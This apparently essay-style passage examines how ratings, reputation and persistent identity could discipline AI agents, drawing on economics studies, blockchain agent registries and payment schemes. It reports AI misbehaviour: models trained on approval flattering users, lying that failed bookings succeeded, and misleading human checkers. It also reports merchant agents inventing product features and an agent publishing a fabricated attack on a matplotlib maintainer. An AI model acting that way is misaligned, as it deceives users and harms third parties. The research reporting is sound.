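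Bad ratings had less effect than Resnick and colleagues expected. They bought from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 further pairs of lots, a small sample, the complaints made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Buyers had good reason to care, because in earlier eBay data small sellers with one bad or neutral rating disappointed 2.5% of later buyers, compared with 0.7% for small sellers with a clean record. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints.

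### Dealers who knew that someone could check

In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2006) studied a market where buyers struggle to judge quality themselves. He sent buyers to 50 dealers at sports-card shows to ask for the same baseball card. Each dealer, unaware of the experiment, received one offer of $20 for a grade 9 card and another of $65 for a perfect grade 10. List then had a professional grading company assess every card.

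Dealers who regularly worked in the area supplied a card about one and a half grades better for the higher offer, while dealers who rarely came there supplied almost the same card for either price. Even the local dealers were not especially generous, since the buyer paid $45 more for a card worth only about $20 more.

List repeated the experiment with tickets from sporting events, which the company did not grade until June 2003. Before it announced the service that April, local dealers gave no better ticket for $30 than for $10. After the announcement, local dealers gave better tickets for $30, but visiting dealers still did not. The local dealers had regular customers all along, but the risk of losing them made the dealers more honest only once an expert could expose a poor ticket. List concludes that reputation and quality monitoring are complements, meaning each does more good when the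 other is present. The ticket results rest on only 150 purchases.

Visiting dealers also made promises more often. Where grading existed or was coming, they claimed a particular grade in 80% of sales, and only about 9% of those claims held up. Local dealers made such claims in 32% of sales, and 47% held up. Jin and Kato (2006), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, bought ungraded baseball cards online, had them graded, and found that unsupported claims like these misled some buyers.

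### Why almost everyone gets five stars

Ratings can also become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016.

Ratings might have risen because the freelancers improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. The comments became warmer, but the stars rose much faster. They attributed more than half of the increase to inflation, while the version published in 2022 attributes "much of" it to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

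For a while, the marketplace also asked employers for feedback that it promised to keep private. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave more than four stars.

The marketplace later began to publish the private scores, averaged over several jobs so that a freelancer could not tell who had given her a low score. The scores started to rise at once, although employers had little reason to fear revenge. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. As high ratings become normal, a middling one does more harm, so employers become even less willing to give it.

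Suppose good workers at first get five stars 50% of the time and bad workers 10% of the time. If a principal thinks an unfamiliar worker is equally likely to be good or bad, a five-star rating should raise her estimate of the chance that the worker is good from 50% to 83%. If rating inflation later raises the two rates to 95% and 70%, the same rating should raise her estimate only to 58%.

Users may rate AI agents more candidly than human workers, because a bad rating for an agent does not cause a person to lose her next job. Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation in impersonal settings such as product reviews, and they cite earlier research in which average ratings on Amazon fell over time. But candid ratings only help if users know whether the agent did good work.

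### Work that users cannot judge

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer often cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973 for services such as car repair, where the expert who recommends the work also sells it. Much of what an AI agent produces is a credence good. A manager who asks for a summary of forty contracts because she has no time to read them won't notice if the summary leaves out a penalty clause.

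Users also see the pleasant parts of an agent's work, such as its speed, before they see its errors. Suppose the dental practice uses an agent to file insurance claims, and staff rate each claim as soon as it is finished. A careful agent gets 2% of claims wrong and a careless one 5%, but staff notice only one error in ten before they give their rating. Errors cause bad ratings for 0.2% of the careful agent's claims and 0.5% of the careless one's. If the careless agent is also faster, and its speed changes one rating in a hundred from bad to good, it ends up with the better score.

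Even experts can misjudge the help they received. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on tasks chosen at random. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with the tools. AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date, but the tools' limitations are a less likely explanation for the programmers' mistake about their own work.

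### Training on approval

Developers can also train later versions of a model on users' ratings, and so reinforce errors that users failed to notice.

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering was partly a result of such training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

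User approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

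Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make bookings through a system that sometimes failed. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, since they gave their rating before they could find out. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, which an average rating would hardly show. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

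The users in that experiment were AI models, but people can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to check the models' answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

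Flattery also makes users more willing to return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to an AI model about their personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its model by ratings and repeat visits would therefore have preferred the flattering one.

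Developers can train against flattery if they measure it separately. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that sycophantic answers were about 70% less common in early use of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that month, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Customer pressure, which had discouraged flattery in April, now partly rewarded it.

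### Public rankings

Someone choosing a model can also consult public rankings based on user votes. On the best known, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Hiding the names keeps users from favoring a famous brand, but they judge only the answer they see and cannot change their vote later.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by user votes, and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's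 data, while 83 open models together received 30%. A developer can use such data to train a model that wins more votes.

The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They argued that versions of a model differ in real quality, so a developer that picks the best is not just picking the luckiest. New votes after release would also correct for luck, provided the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but it gave the public a different version, which later ranked about thirtieth.

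The operators then tightened their rules to make rankings reproducible. They also built an adjustment for length and formatting into the standard ranking, so that a long answer full of headings has less of an advantage. But they defended private testing. Adjustments of this kind also cannot detect a confident error that the voter missed.

### Penalties based on complaints

The company that runs a marketplace faces the same difficulty as a voter, because it cannot check every claim a seller makes. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that needs only customers' complaints. They simulated a market in which AI agents wrote product listings for 30 competing merchants. Each agent knew some of its product's real features and could invent others, such as "waterproof" or "organic". Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features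 the agents added were false, depending on the model, even when they were told to be honest.

Complaints are an imperfect guide because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The simulated marketplace therefore lowered a merchant's rating after each round by

penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of buyers who complain, and *τ* is the threshold below which the marketplace does not penalize complaints. *τ* was about 7.5%, somewhat above the 5% of satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. A merchant with 6% complaints is not penalized, and one with 10% is penalized for the 2.5 points above the threshold. The constant *c* sets the severity of the penalty.

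The rating *r* runs from 0 to 1, and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants. Buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so each complaint against it probably reflects more lies. With *λ* at 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant rated 1 as for a merchant rated 0. The marketplace cannot observe how much less carefully buyers check, so it has to assume a value.

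Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, but between 89% and 96% under rules without the threshold, because mistaken complaints lowered their ratings. The rule also protected buyers better than the alternatives on all four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

The penalty alone barely reduced lying, much as Erlei and Meub's simulated sellers hardly changed when buyers could recognise them. Lying fell sharply only when the software added a note after each drop in rating, warning the agent that its last change was hurting its rating and sales and instructing it to reverse that change. Agents without a lasting memory of the note went back to lying once their ratings recovered. When agents kept the note in memory, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

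Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because agents that could lie without penalty went on lying. A simpler explanation is that the agents obeyed the note. The comparison group's note was of similar length but did not tell them to reverse anything, so the experiment cannot distinguish agents protecting their sales from agents following instructions. Customers benefit either way, but the note has to come from whoever controls the agent's instructions.

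The company that runs the merchant agent loses sales when its rating falls, so it has a reason to add the note, though it could also decide that lying is still profitable. A merchant that lies strategically can keep complaints just below the threshold. If 30% of misled buyers complain, it could mislead 10% of its buyers and still draw complaints from only 7.5% of all buyers.

Yang and colleagues describe product features as credence properties, but their penalty depends on some buyers finding out the truth. A buyer discovers that a jacket is not waterproof the first time it rains, but may never discover that a cotton shirt is not organic. If misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, the penalty stops working. It would barely work on an agent whose errors stay hidden for months.

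### Ratings that agents share

AI agents could also rate each other's work. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Raters score the interaction from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) against written descriptions, and can add their reasons and measurements. A small AI model can rate each use automatically, so the system does not depend on people to leave reviews.

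An agent starts with a score of 0.5, which changes only as evidence builds up. One rating of 0 lowers it to 0.46, and ten in quick succession would lower it to about 0.18. Old ratings lose half their weight every three days, so an agent needs new good ratings to keep a high score.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations with several kinds of dishonest agent. Some always gave wrong answers, some gave every rival the lowest rating, and some praised their own group and condemned everyone else. Others built up a good record before they started misbehaving, and Cairn detected 95% of these before the simulation ended. On average, faulty agents' scores were within 0.02 of their actual success rates.

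Detection worked only while honest raters were in the majority. As the slanderers approached half of all raters, nearly every honest agent looked dishonest. A dishonest operator could try to create a dishonest majority with false identities. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most feedback in blockchain registries of AI agents had no verifiable transaction behind it.

Detection of bad agents also almost collapsed when agents used only partners with good scores, because nobody gathered new evidence about the rest. Detection worked well when agents chose partners at random or merely favoured those with higher scores. Some users therefore have to keep taking a risk on doubtful agents so that others can avoid them.

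The simulated raters always knew whether an answer was right, so these tests leave out the problem of credence goods. Cairn's trial on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came closer to real conditions. An AI model scored three comments from each of 5,000 agents, and its scores were almost uncorrelated with the agents' upvotes (0.03). A second model largely agreed with the first. The two models may make the same mistakes, but the result gives further reason to doubt that popularity measures quality.

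A tool or agent with a low score loses some of its traffic, and its operator bears the loss. A rater faces no penalty for lying, because the formula does not account for the rater's honesty. The operator of a badly rated agent can improve the agent or wait for its score to recover. If nobody rated the agent for nine days, its score would rise from 0.18 back to 0.44, close to that of an agent with no record.

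## Can a persistent identity give an AI agent a reputation to lose?

In Cairn, a service where AI agents rate one another, an agent with many bad ratings scores lower than one with no ratings. The operator of a badly rated agent could therefore gain more by registering it again under a new name than by improving it. A persistent identity, meaning an identifier that stays with the same agent across tasks and customers, prevents this only if the operator cannot easily get another one.

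### Why strangers have to pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models a large group of people who repeatedly meet at random and choose each time whether to cooperate. Anyone can drop a name with a bad record and return as a stranger. If others treat strangers as well as people with clean records, cheating carries no penalty. Much cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment for a while from people with established names.

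Suppose that clients always find out when the software contractor saves $1,000 by skipping tests, but that she can start again under a new name for free. If the dues are $100 a month, meaning that clients pay newcomers that much less than established contractors, they have to last 15 months to deter her. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth about $1,020 today, just more than the $1,000 she would save. Honest newcomers bear the same loss.

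Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in a large group can achieve significantly more cooperation than this, if people have finite lives and occasionally make mistakes. Trusting all newcomers until one of them cheats would be little kinder in a large group, because someone would soon cheat or slip up, and the group would then distrust every later newcomer.

A marketplace could instead charge for new names. A $1,000 fee would deter the contractor about as well as 15 months of low pay, and clients could then pay newcomers in full from the start. But the fee would shut out anyone who expected to earn less than $1,000, such as a student with one small program to sell.

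Waiting periods are a weaker obstacle for AI agents than for people. A contractor can build only one new career at a time, whereas an operator can register a hundred agents, give each a few honest jobs and keep them in reserve. If one earns a bad record, the operator can replace it with another that already looks experienced. A fee for each identity is harder to avoid, because the operator has to pay it for all hundred agents.

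### Names for sale

An operator can also buy an old name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, in a market where customers cannot see a name change hands. Names always sell in this market, and some bad sellers buy good ones. If customers believed that only good sellers bought good names, they would trust whoever held one, so bad sellers would want to buy them too.

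Kreps's argument that an owner will protect a name she plans to sell still has some support. Tadelis (*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, 2001) found that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. But Filipovich (2000) studied several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and concluded that trade in names does not improve outcomes and can make them worse.

Suppose the software firm that supplies the dental practice closes and sells its well-rated agent to another company, which replaces the model with a cheaper one. The practice still sees the same name and ratings, although the agent that earned them no longer exists. The first owner had a reason to be honest until the sale, but the practice now gets worse service because the new owner cut costs.

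### What an identifier proves

An identifier can attach to a session, a configured agent, a model version or a company. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed attaching one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up information about it and similar systems, including safety certificates and past incidents. Aviation investigators can similarly identify a particular Boeing 747 and look up faults that affect other 747s.

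A session has nothing to lose, so an identifier cannot discipline it. But if an agent is damaging someone's server, that person could use the identifier to find out whom to ask to shut the agent down. An investigator could also use it to trace several incidents to the same operator or model.

Companies have begun to offer "know your agent" checks, named after banks' "know your customer" checks. In October 2025, for example, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved shopping agents sign their requests so that online shops can distinguish them from unknown programs.

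Such a signature depends on a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer held the secret key. But the signature would look the same if a thief had copied the key, or if the operator had changed the agent's model or instructions. A shop can therefore know which company is responsible for an agent, but it needs separate evidence of how the agent behaves, such as earlier customers' reports or an independent test.

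### The Ethereum registries

Marco De Rossi and three co-authors proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025 as a way to combine identity with such evidence. It is a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record that many computers maintain together. It lets strangers' agents look one another up without a central company.

ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, a token that its owner can sell or give away, and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds scores from customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the work or by secure hardware that certifies which program ran.

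The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined everything recorded in them on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. It found 173,473 registered identities and about 155,000 feedback records, but no working validation registry on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
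| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the registered identities were placeholders. Only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Owners who added the link after registering usually did so within a day, so few of the empty entries are likely to become working agents.

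Placeholders need not be fraudulent. A platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Such transfers make a change of owner harder to interpret. Customers in Tadelis's model can't see changes of ownership, but anyone can see when an ERC-8004 identity changes hands and could ignore the ratings from before that date. They would also need to distinguish a sale from a platform delivering an identity to its intended user, and they would still miss a sale in which the owner handed over the secret key.

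### A good score for less than six cents

The reputation registry has no common scale, so an average of its entries has no clear meaning. Reviewers may enter almost any number and label it as they like. Some used scores from 0 to 5, some from 0 to 100, and others recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. Even entries labeled "review" used both the 0 to 5 and the 0 to 100 scales.

The registry's built-in summary is also a plain average, so one extreme entry can move it by any amount. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9, but a single entry of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero. Limiting every entry to between 0 and 100 would not be enough, because an agent with two ratings averaging 85 would need only one more rating of 100 to reach 90. On each blockchain, one top rating would be enough to lift the median agent to 90.

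Reviewers do not have to show that they ever used the agent. At least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study period, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made any payment of the kind that the agents' usual payment system uses.

An agent's owner is not allowed to rate it, but can do so from a new account. Security researchers call false identities that one party creates to fake support Sybil identities. The study flagged reviewers as Sybils if the first money in their accounts came from the same source. A shared source is suggestive but not conclusive, because a platform that pays its users' fees could create the same pattern. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels for different agents, which independent customers would be unlikely to do.

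Among agents that also had other reviews, feedback from flagged reviewers raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9. Dishonest operators may have lowered scores to harm rivals, although some of these reviewers may have given everyone a score in the seventies.

Little money was at risk when the researchers collected their data. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, and the mean was $16.74. Still, the median was about 259 times the cost of faking a rating. If customers began to rely on these scores for larger payments, fraud would become more profitable while its cost stayed the same.

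*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends requiring proof of a transaction with each rating, replacing the average rating with the median and limiting each reviewer's influence. These changes would help, but an operator could pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, so proof of payment would cost a fraudster little more than the transaction fees.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026. It proposes limiting what buyers can lose instead of giving each agent a score. In this system, participants extend one another limited amounts of trust, measured in money, and a payment can go through only if a chain of unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest participants have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's agents, honest buyers have no more than $20 at risk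 at any one time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more identities that vouch for one another.

In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. But a new seller has to pay a fee, much like the fee for a new name, to one of a set of trusted participants, and someone has to choose those participants. A trusted seller can also still cheat up to the limit.

### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

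Gatta and colleagues modelled a seller who earns a good reputation and then decides whether to keep it. A higher score and a longer record bring the seller's agent more business. In each period, the seller can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money that customers have entrusted to the agent and start again under a new identity. A better reputation increases both future fees and the amount available to steal.

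The effect of a better reputation is easiest to calculate when reputation changes very slowly. For each extra dollar of business per period, an honest seller gains the fee now and in every later period, which is worth fee/(1−*δ*) today. A thief gains the stealable share once. With no deposit at risk, a better reputation strengthens discipline if

fee / (1 − *δ*) > stealable share

In one of the paper's main examples, the fee is 6% and the stealable share is 70%. With these values, if the discount factor *δ* is below about 0.914, each improvement in reputation adds more to the reward for theft than to the reward for honesty.

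This threshold shows how temptation changes as the reputation grows, but whether theft is profitable also depends on the cost of starting again. Suppose returning under a new identity costs $500 and the new identity attracts only $100 of business per period.

| Business per period | Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.90 | $1,200 | $954 |
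| $8,000 | 0.90 | $4,800 | $5,154 |
| $2,000 | 0.95 | $2,400 | $1,014 |
| $8,000 | 0.95 | $9,600 | $5,214 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the seller is honest while the agent is small but steals once the agent handles more than about $4,460 per period. A customer who relied on the long, clean record would be dealing with the seller just as theft became worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.95, the larger agent has more reason than the smaller one to stay honest.

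Whether a discount factor of 0.914 is demanding depends on the length of a period. If a period is one day, a seller with that discount factor would be extraordinarily impatient, valuing a dollar due in a month at only 7 cents today. But a seller who expects a one-in-ten chance each period that a newer model will take away all its customers has a discount factor of at most 0.9. The amount of money the agent holds also matters, because customers who pay after each small job leave less to steal than customers who pay months in advance.

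Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. The slow-reputation result was nearly exact when each period's news made up 0.1% of the agent's reputation, but it became less accurate as they raised that weight to 20%. When reputation changed faster, a better reputation could raise temptation at some levels and reduce it at others, so the 0.914 threshold is not a general rule for rating systems.

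The temptation to steal also depends on what happens to the agent's old identity afterward. In the model, making a thief start again with almost no reputation generally deters theft better than letting it continue under its old name with a somewhat lower score. A marketplace that averages one theft into 1,000 good ratings therefore deters theft less than one that closes the account. Closing accounts works only if new accounts have to build up business slowly.

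### What a deposit adds

A stake is money or property that someone deposits and forfeits on misconduct. Each dollar staked reduces the gain from theft by a dollar. But staking also costs honest operators money, because they could have used the funds elsewhere. If tying up one dollar costs *a* per period, the present value of the cost is *a*/(1−*δ*). The stake clearly strengthens discipline if this is less than the dollar at risk, or *a* < 1−*δ*.

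Suppose the seller handling $8,000 per period, with a discount factor of 0.90, has to deposit a 20% stake, or $1,600, and tying up each dollar costs 3 cents per period. Staying honest is now worth $4,320 and stealing about $3,550, so the stake is enough to prevent theft. If the stake were below about 14%, a better reputation would still increase the temptation to steal.

A stake can deter theft less well if it is expensive to hold. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit on *a* is 5 cents. Above that limit, a larger stake can make theft relatively more attractive to the busiest agents because it reduces the value of staying honest. In the slow-reputation case, a larger stake never turns an honest seller into a thief as long as the fee still exceeds the cost of the stake. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

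They also found that a larger stake leads honest sellers to put less effort into quality, because extra business becomes less profitable. A marketplace should therefore require a stake no larger than it needs to prevent theft.

Someone has to establish misconduct before anyone can seize a stake. This is easy if an agent took a payment and delivered nothing. But if the software contractor had posted a stake, she could still have skipped the tests without losing it, because nobody could have proved it. A stake also disciplines only the operator or other backer who posted it, not the model.

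### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an AI agent with its own name, account and public record published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, and nobody could tell who was running the agent. Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The project accepts AI-written code only if a person who understands it is involved.

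Willison (2026) recounts that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task labelled as suitable for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then researched him online and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It invented some of the details. It later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

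Shambaugh publicly asked whoever was running the agent to contact him. The operator came forward about six days after the attack, but only anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said nobody had ordered or reviewed the post and the agent had used models from several providers.

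The operator usually replied to the agent in five to ten words, and in one reply told it to respond to comments without asking first. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down. An operator whose own name was on the account would probably have supervised the agent more closely, or at least taken the post down.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. No one can verify the operator's story, because the operator is anonymous.

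Shambaugh lost the most. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and future employers and any AI system that searches for his name can now find a hostile article about him. He thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he already understood how such agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet, so someone else might have suffered more.

The agent's proposal failed, but the agent could still make others. The operator lost an account, which had gone inactive by the time Shambaugh wrote his last post. No model developer suffered an obvious penalty, and deciding which one to blame would have been hard. Shambaugh had found clues about the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

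The dispute had clearer consequences for the news site Ars Technica, which published an article about it containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under its statement. Shambaugh saw this as an example of reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site needed to win back their trust.

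MJ Rathbun's public record helped the investigation. GitHub's activity data showed that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the view that software was running the account. Other maintainers could also recognise the name and refuse its code. So the identity had some selection effect, but it provided little discipline because no one could connect it to a person.

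GitHub's terms already require a human to take responsibility for an automated account and provide a valid email address. That gives GitHub a way to contact someone, but it does not help a victim find the operator. Under the system Chan and colleagues propose, Shambaugh could have used the agent's identifier to ask for it to be shut down, instead of appealing to its unknown owner on his blog.

### Who is setting up identity schemes?

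Payment companies have a direct reason to identify agents because they often handle disputed purchases. Visa has its scheme, and Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, which lets registered agents pay with special tokens instead of the customer's card number. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol that September. The customer signs a statement of what an agent may buy, so a shop can later show that the customer authorised the purchase.

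These schemes are mainly about permission. They can help settle whether a customer agreed to buy a $400 coat, but they give the next customer little information about whether the agent chooses good coats.

Governments have mostly worked on guidance and standards. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents suggests linking an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on a project about how organisations should identify software agents and control what they may do. Neither required people to register agents they run on home computers.

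The European Union's AI Act requires companies to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this rule doesn't require them to name the operator. EU law also requires member states to offer digital identity wallets to people and businesses by the end of 2026. The wallets identify people and companies, not agents, but an operator might one day use one to sign for an agent.

### Names, privacy and open access

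The strongest argument for linking agents to people is that a person or company can have a future to protect, which an agent lacks. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have faced a penalty if the account had been linked to a name, and could not have escaped it by registering another agent, because that agent would have been linked to the same person. The link would also make legal liability more useful, because a victim has to know whom to sue.

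Publicly linking an agent's identity to its user would expose a lot about ordinary people. If someone's agent books a clinic appointment, contacts a lawyer and applies for a job under one permanent identifier, anyone who collects the records could learn about all three. People who need anonymity for good reasons, such as whistleblowers, would have to avoid agents or risk exposure.

Identity checks could also shut people out. A student without a company or the right documents might be unable to offer a useful agent, and a payment company that approves agents could favour its business partners. The checks would still miss many offenders. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can set up without registering, so only the websites and services that agents use could enforce identity checks.

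Keeping the operator's name private until it is needed would remove much of the privacy problem. Number plates work roughly this way, since a witness can report a car's plate without knowing who owns it. A registrar could check an operator's identity, give each agent a public identifier and reveal the name only to a court or after a serious complaint. This would protect users from other customers, but they would still have to trust the registrar with their data.

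Friedman and Resnick showed how to use standard encryption to create free pseudonyms that a person cannot replace. Each person could have only one such name in a given marketplace, without revealing a legal name to anyone there. All of an operator's agents would appear under that name, so a bad record would follow the operator to the next agent. This would deter cheating better than an ordinary anonymous account, although the operator could still borrow or buy someone else's name.

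The case for identification is strongest when an agent can seriously harm strangers. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified for systems with a large effect on the world, such as those that make financial transactions or contact people. An agent that only reads public web pages may need no identifier. An agent that publishes articles about people should have an operator those people can contact, and one that holds customers' money may also need a stake. GitHub could apply such a rule to automated accounts without requiring every human contributor to give a legal name.
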